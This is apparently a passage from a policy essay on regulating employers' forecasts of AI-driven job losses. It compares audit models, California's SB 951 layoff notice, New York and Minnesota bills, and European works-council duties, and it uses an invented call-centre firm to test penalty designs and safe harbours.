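Switzerland's equal-pay audits show how little a narrow audit can achieve. Employers with at least 100 staff have to analyse whether they pay women and men equally, then have an outside body check the analysis. Under the *Federal Act on Gender Equality* (Lawbrary), the employer can choose a licensed audit firm, an equality organisation or the employees' own representatives. An audit firm only has to verify that the analysis was "formally correct" (droit-bilingue.ch, *Federal Act of 24 March 1995 on Gender Equality*, 1995). The checklist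 from the Federal Office for Gender Equality includes whether the data match the payroll, which month the employer used and whom it left out. Similar checks at the invented firm would confirm that it had 330 agents in December, but not whether 400 was a fair baseline.

More than half of the Swiss companies had not met their equal pay obligations, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss companies failing to observe equal pay obligations*. In June 2026 the upper house of parliament voted to let the duty expire in 2032 (blue News, 2026). The Swiss government also reviews pay at some companies. INFRAS's *Impact of the Swiss Confederation's wage equality reviews* found that some of them later adjusted wages, and one overhauled its whole pay system.

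Each possible auditor of an AI forecast has a different weakness:

| Auditor | Independence | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Doesn't depend on the firm for fees, though it may face political pressure | Can compare many firms, but may have few staff who understand AI systems | Can demand records if the law allows it |
| Accountant | Weak if the firm chooses and pays | Good at checking payroll, less used to estimating counterfactuals | Often knows the firm's books already |
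| Union's expert | Independent of management, but works for people with a stake in the answer | Can learn from agents how the work has changed, may need help with statistics | Can talk to agents, but may have to bargain for the logs |
| Academic | Usually good, unless the data come from an interested company | Best at estimating counterfactuals | Depends on someone agreeing to share data |

The Copilot study is an example of the academic's problem. Raymond and Dillon needed GitHub's licence and contract records for it. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so the company that supplied the data also had an interest in the result.

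Under the international principles that Pinto and colleagues apply to environmental projects, the developer must carry out follow-up and the regulator must ensure that it happens. Similarly, the invented firm could keep the records and a regulator could assign the auditor. An accountant could check the headcount, and the union's expert could check how much work the system does. Academics could estimate how many jobs were displaced once the regulator had collected records from enough firms.

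## Making employers answer for their forecasts

An auditor can show that the invented firm forecast 48 lost posts and lost 70, but the firm has little reason to care unless someone can order the audit and act on the result. Any rule on AI and jobs can therefore be judged by whether it requires employers to make a forecast, has someone check it, and imposes consequences if it was wrong. The US laws passed so far mostly require employers to explain layoffs they have already decided on. Laws in some European countries, though much older than today's AI, come closer to doing all three.

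### California's layoff notice

California's SB 951 began as a much stronger bill than the one Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes a spring version that would have required 90 days' notice before AI or other automation eliminated 25 jobs, or a quarter of the workforce if that was fewer. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because AI had taken it over. At firms with more than 100 workers, the people affected could have bid first for other openings.

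By June the notice period was down to 60 days. The employers' groups quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951* (2026) called this a modest improvement but still opposed the bill. They objected to the 25-worker trigger, the inclusion of independent contractors, and the requirement to name the AI system and its vendor. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show that later versions dropped the lower trigger, the hiring notice and the right of first bid.

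California employers already had to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75 employees. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoff, the notice must also give the number, occupations and location of the jobs lost to it, the work it will take over and the type of system. The state will publish summaries of these notices. The law firm Littler notes that the coverage thresholds, notice period and penalties are unchanged. An employer that gives no notice owes each worker up to 60 days' back pay and benefits and can be fined up to $500 a day.

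Giella gives July 2027 as the law's starting date, but the enacted text sets no date. Most California laws without one take effect on the 1 January after they are enacted, so a cautious employer would prepare for January.

Like other layoff notices, this one doesn't cover posts that a firm leaves unfilled. Even the abandoned hiring notice would have missed the 48 posts in the invented firm's middle case, because it applied only to employers that stopped hiring for a job permanently, and the firm would still hire 52 agents. In its worst case, the firm lays off 50 agents and must send a notice if they all work at one large site and leave in the same month. The state's definition of a mass layoff doesn't cover them if they are spread across eight centres of 50 people each, or if they leave in two rounds of 25 more than a month apart.

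The Legislature may still add hiring back to the law. By January 2028 the state's employment department must report to the Legislature on how AI affects hiring, and the report may recommend public notice of hiring freezes. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), the bill's sponsor, celebrated the signing but said work remained.

### New York, Connecticut and Congress

No employer has yet cited AI on New York's layoff form, which has included a question about it since 2025. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames the lack of clear guidance on what counts and on whether employers must answer. A Connecticut law that took effect in October also requires employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI contributed, but it is too new to judge. California's notice should be harder to fill in carelessly, because an employer that blames AI has to name the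 work the system will do. But an employer that doesn't want to blame AI can still leave that part out.

New York's AI Labor Information Act, the yearly reporting bill described earlier, would collect more. It would apply to any business that is publicly traded or has more than 50 employees (New York State Senate, 2026). *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*, a survey of state bills, gives the threshold as 100 employees, but the threshold in the bill is 50. The Legislature passed the bill in June 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 4 September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026), and it was not among the state laws that Giella listed on 3 December.

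Hochul has until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the bill, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). If she signs, the first reports are due on 1 March 2027 and cover 2026. Most employers would then have to estimate AI's effect on a year for which they recorded no baseline. The bill sets no penalty for a poor estimate, only one of up to $500 a day for not reporting, and employers have 90 days to correct that failure.

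Critics doubt that the estimates would mean much. The Post-Journal (2026) reports that the state senator George Borrello asked on the Senate floor how anyone could know whether AI was having an effect. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and that the bill doesn't distinguish between the two. He made an exception for clear cases, such as replacing support agents with chatbots. Yet the invented firm's department is such a case, and its loss of 48 posts could still mean either 28 or 48 displaced jobs, depending on what would have happened to sales.

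Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, suggested that the state get data from AI companies instead of relying mainly on employers' own reports. Those companies could probably show how much work a customer passes to their systems, which is the adoption figure in the headcount formula, but they would not know how many people the customer would otherwise have employed.

The bill's supporters want the data mainly for planning. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), yearly reports would show where the state should invest in retraining. The data can serve this purpose even if individual firms' estimates are far off, provided they aren't all too high or all too low. If most firms count only layoffs and ignore jobs left unfilled, the state could send retraining money to the wrong industries.

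Under the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill in Congress, companies and federal agencies would submit reports and the Department of Labor would publish the totals. The bill was one of six federal bills on AI and work introduced in the year to March 2026, according to *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI questions whether employers can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to lose their jobs.

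### Bills that would apply before deployment

Two state bills come closer to requiring a forecast because they would apply before the employer uses the system. Minnesota's HF 4369 would require employers to give workers' representatives, the state and local officials 90 days' notice before deploying technology that could displace jobs, HR Dive reports. An employer that didn't comply could lose state contracts and pay up to $10,000 per employee. Affected workers would also get a 90-day transition period with continued wages and access to retraining.

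The Minnesota trigger requires an employer to predict only whether displacement is possible. The invented firm could not honestly say no, since it forecasts a 30% chance of losing more than 50 posts. But it could also give notice for every new piece of software, and staff would soon learn to ignore the notices. The size of the fine depends heavily on what "per employee" means. It would be $480,000 if it applied to the 48 posts the firm expects to lose, and $4 million if it applied to all 400 agents.

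New York's S1854 would require certain businesses to file an AI impact assessment with the labor department before they start using an AI system. The summary in LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* doesn't mention a headcount forecast. The bill would also add a 2% surcharge on the business income of corporations that use AI or displace more than a set number of workers with it. If the state used the assessments to help decide who owed the surcharge, employers would have a strong reason to keep their job-loss figures low.

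### What employers must tell a works council

In several European countries, staff elect a works council, which the employer must inform and consult before making certain decisions. Dutch law comes closest to requiring a workforce impact assessment. Under Article 25 of the Works Councils Act, an employer must ask the council for advice before introducing an important new technology, early enough for the advice to affect the decision. The employer must explain in writing its reasons, the consequences it expects for staff, and what it plans to do about them.

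If a Dutch employer rejects its works council's advice, it has to wait a month before going ahead. During that month, the council can appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist court in Amsterdam, which can order the employer to withdraw a decision that it could not reasonably have made. Under Article 25, the invented firm would have to tell its agents' representatives about the 48 posts before buying the system, but it wouldn't have to give a range, a probability or a no-AI baseline. The court considers whether the decision was reasonable, not whether the forecast later came true.

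Germany's Works Constitution Act has explicitly covered AI since 2021. Employers must tell the works council in good time about plans to use AI in working procedures, and the council can bring in an expert to assess it. Employers must also share their plans for future staffing. An employer that gives untrue, incomplete or late information on these points can be fined up to €10,000, which is a small amount for a firm with 2,000 employees.

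German law can also make a firm pay for departing from an agreed plan. When a major change threatens serious disadvantages for staff, the employer must negotiate with the works council over how to carry it out. Suppose the invented firm signs an agreement to cut 48 posts without layoffs and then dismisses 20 agents anyway. Those 20 could sue for severance pay unless the firm had a compelling reason. The law enforces the agreement, so it would not punish an honest forecast that turned out wrong because sales fell.

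French employers with at least 50 staff have to consult an elected committee before introducing new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's use of new AI tools because it had started a pilot before the committee gave its opinion. The court treated the pilot as the start of deployment. If other courts follow this ruling, the invented firm would have to consult its committee before the pilot, when it could only say that the system might save 20% to 70% of the time on the work it handled. The firm should then have to consult the committee again once it has the pilot results. Otherwise the committee will have given its opinion only on the least accurate forecast.

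Courts have not always sided with works councils. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The works council had relied partly on its right under German law to a say over technology that can monitor staff, but the employer couldn't see what people did in those accounts. Neither the French nor the German case tested a forecast of job losses.

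| Rule | Must the employer forecast? | Who can challenge the forecast? | What can an error cost the employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 951 | No, it gives notice of layoffs it has decided on | Workers can sue over a missing notice | Nothing for a wrong forecast, since it makes none |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act (unsigned) | No, it estimates last year's effect | The labor department reviews reports | Nothing, if it filed a report |
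| Minnesota HF 4369 (bill) | Only whether the technology could displace jobs | Workers' representatives and the state receive the notice | A fine if it should have given notice |
| Dutch Works Councils Act | Yes, the expected consequences for staff | The works council, in court | A court may block the decision |
| German Works Constitution Act | Yes, staffing plans and effects on work | The works council, with an expert | A small fine if the information was untrue, severance if it broke an agreement |

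None of these rules requires anyone to compare the forecast with the payroll a year later. Researchers don't seem to have made that comparison for the forecasts employers give their works councils either, probably in part because those documents usually stay inside the firm. Consultation rights may still improve forecasts by letting workers challenge them early. Commonwealth Bank's union challenged the bank on call volumes, but only after the bank had announced the cuts.

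### National employment impact assessments

In South Korea, an "employment impact assessment" is a study of how government policy affects jobs, commissioned by the labour ministry under the Framework Act on Employment Policy. In October 2025, China's Communist Party leadership called for better employment impact assessment and early warning during the 2026–2030 plan, and for a response to the effects of new technology on jobs. Neither country uses the term for a firm's forecast.

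In both countries, the assessments are meant to guide officials. If a government subsidised software for call centres, officials might assess the effect on employment across the industry, but a firm that bought the software would not have to file its own forecast. Such studies are more like regulatory impact analyses than company forecasts, and there is little public evidence on how accurate they have been. They could still help the invented firm forecast conditions that affect other employers too, such as the demand for support agents.

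### Why firms would misstate the number

A firm may want to give different forecasts to different people. A low forecast helps keep its agents from leaving, and each legal duty that depends on AI displacement gives the firm another reason to forecast low. New Jersey's proposed law, for instance, would require 90 days' notice when AI causes the layoff of more than 25 people and set penalties of up to $3,000 per affected worker, so an employer could save money by attributing the layoffs to falling sales.

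Investors may want to hear a high number of job losses from AI. *SB 951* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume.org, a job-search site, in which 59% admitted stressing AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The payments company Block cut its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI in a letter to shareholders. Oracle told investors in June that AI had led to reductions in its workforce, which had fallen by about 21,000 in a year, but it didn't say how much of the fall was due to AI.

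Employers blamed AI for 21% of the job cuts they announced nationally from January to November 2026, and for none of the layoffs they reported on New York's form. The two figures cover different places and different kinds of cuts, so they don't prove that anyone lied, but the gap is large enough to suggest that employers' explanations depend on whom they are telling.

A regulator could deal with this by requiring the firm to file any estimate it has given its board, its investors or the vendor, along with its official forecast. If the board paper for the AI system assumes savings from 150 fewer agents and the official forecast shows 20 fewer, the firm would have to explain the difference. California's June draft had a similar provision, which would have let anyone report an employer for skipping the notice, using its public statements, shareholder reports or filings with the US financial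 regulator as evidence. The enacted law doesn't include this provision.

### Penalties for missing, false and wrong forecasts

Fining a firm for not filing is the easiest penalty to enforce, since the regulator only has to check whether a form arrived. A fine of $500 a day comes to $182,500 a year. If an agent costs the invented firm $50,000 a year, cutting 48 posts saves $2.4 million a year, so the fine wouldn't deter a firm determined to say nothing. Most firms would probably file anyway, to avoid the publicity. But they could file something as vague as "some roles may change", so the regulator should treat a forecast as missing unless it names the unit, measure, baseline, date and data source.

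Punishing false statements is harder, because the regulator has to show that the firm didn't believe its number when it filed it. An inaccurate forecast is weak evidence of that, and a budget from the same month with a very different headcount is much stronger. The right to inspect the firm's planning documents therefore matters more than the size of the fine. California's June draft would have let the state's Labor Commissioner examine an employer's books.

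Fining firms for inaccurate forecasts would mostly punish bad luck. Managers' one-year headcount forecasts for a group of 400 typically miss by about 61 people. Suppose the regulator fined every firm whose forecast missed by more than 20. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 61, an honest firm with an unbiased forecast would be fined about three times in four. It could avoid the fine by timing its cuts around the headcount, which would make the forecast look accurate without giving the agents any useful information.

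If firms were fined only for losing more posts than they forecast, they would inflate their forecasts. Suppose the fine is $10,000 for each post beyond the forecast, and each extra post in the forecast costs the firm $1,000 because worried agents leave. Raising the forecast by one post then saves the firm money as long as the chance of exceeding it is above 10%, so the firm would publish the number it has only a 10% chance of exceeding. If it expected to lose 47 posts, with a standard deviation of 61, it would tell its agents that about 125 posts were going (47 + 1.28 × 61).

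Scoring probabilities avoids some of this, but the penalties would have to be very large. In the earlier example, a firm that believed it had a 30% chance of losing more than 50 posts could save $200,000 by stating 5%. This would worsen its expected Brier score by 0.0625, so the regulator would have to charge $3.2 million per point ($200,000/0.0625) to cancel the gain. The firm could still gain from a milder understatement, such as 20%. An honest firm with the same 30% risk would pay about $670,000 on average, because stating the true probability still gives an expected score of 0.21.

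The regulator could refund each firm the average payment, so that honest firms would roughly break even over many forecasts. But a firm that deploys AI only once would still face a large gamble. It seems better to publish the scores of large employers that make many forecasts, and to audit those with poor records more closely. An audit would take some of an honest firm's time, but the firm wouldn't be fined for an unexpected recession.

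### Protection for honest forecasts

Employers fear that any number they publish will be used against them in a lawsuit. A safe harbour would protect them from liability for a forecast that turned out wrong if they made it in good faith. US securities law already has one for companies' financial forecasts. Under a 1995 act, investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a forecast if the company attached meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false.

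Unions could reasonably reply that the 1995 act also encouraged companies to attach pages of standard warnings. A safe harbour for job forecasts should depend on steps harder to copy from a template. The invented firm might qualify by filing its baseline before deployment, showing how it reached 48, keeping its call logs and updating the forecast after the pilot. California's June draft moved in this direction by letting a court reduce a penalty if the employer had investigated reasonably and in good faith.

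The employers' coalition also argued that naming the system, the vendor and the reason for buying it would reveal trade secrets, and pointed out that firms don't have to publish their budgets when they blame layoffs on the economy. The final California law dropped the requirement to disclose the vendor and the reason, but firms must still disclose the type of system and the work it takes over. This seems a sensible compromise, because a description such as "a system that answers billing questions" would tell a billing agent much more than it would tell a rival firm.

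New York's bill would go further by publishing only combined figures, by sector, region and business size. Firms might give franker estimates if neither their staff nor their investors could read them. But a call-center agent can't use a sector average to decide whether to retrain, and combining the figures also hides each firm's forecast from the people most likely to spot a mistake in it. The agents at the invented firm know whether call volumes are falling, but a state official who receives thousands of reports does not.

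The firm could instead give its full forecast to the regulator and the union under a duty of confidence, and give each agent the range for their own department. The regulator could publish the forecast and result together after the audit, when the commercial details would be out of date. Even pooled figures could identify the employer in a small region with one large call centre, so the regulator would need to combine that region's figures with those of neighbouring regions.

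The cost of collecting notices looks small. California's employment department put the June version of SB 951 at $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run. Auditing forecasts would cost more, because each audit needs an estimate of the no-AI headcount. Employers would also have costs. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 because of these costs and the potential penalties. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* calls the yearly report "intensive". A regulator could limit the burden by asking for forecasts only for large deployments and auditing a random sample of them.

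### Duties that start with the forecast

A forecast would matter more to the agents if it entitled them to benefits such as retraining, severance or first choice of other jobs. Unions made this argument for the right of first bid in SB 951. Public employers objected that the right would conflict with civil service rules, which require them to fill posts by examination and seniority.

If such duties start at a threshold, firms have a reason to forecast just below it. If the invented firm owed everyone retraining once it expected to lose 50 posts, an estimate of 48 would look suspicious even if it were honest. Duties that grew with each post lost would remove the reason to stay under a particular number, though the firm would still save a little by forecasting slightly fewer losses.

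A regulator could offset that by charging for both the forecast and any shortfall. Suppose the firm pays a retraining fund $5,000 for each post it forecasts losing and $10,000 for each post it loses beyond the forecast. Adding a post to the forecast always costs $5,000 but saves $10,000 only if actual losses exceed the forecast, so it is worthwhile only while the chance of that is above 50%. The firm therefore does best to forecast its median estimate, which is about 47 posts if its errors are symmetrical. If each forecast post also costs the firm $1,000 because agents leave, its best forecast falls to about 32, so the regulator would need to set the second charge somewhat higher.

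Nobody appears to have tried this with job forecasts, and it has problems. The regulator would have to adjust the baseline to avoid charging a firm for jobs lost to weak sales, and the firm would dispute the adjustment. The charge would also make it more expensive to replace people, which unions might welcome and employers would call a tax on AI. Senator Michelle Hinchey, who sponsored New York's reporting bill, first proposed such a tax but removed it because nobody could say clearly where the money would go. A fund to retrain the firm's own agents would at least give the money a clear use.
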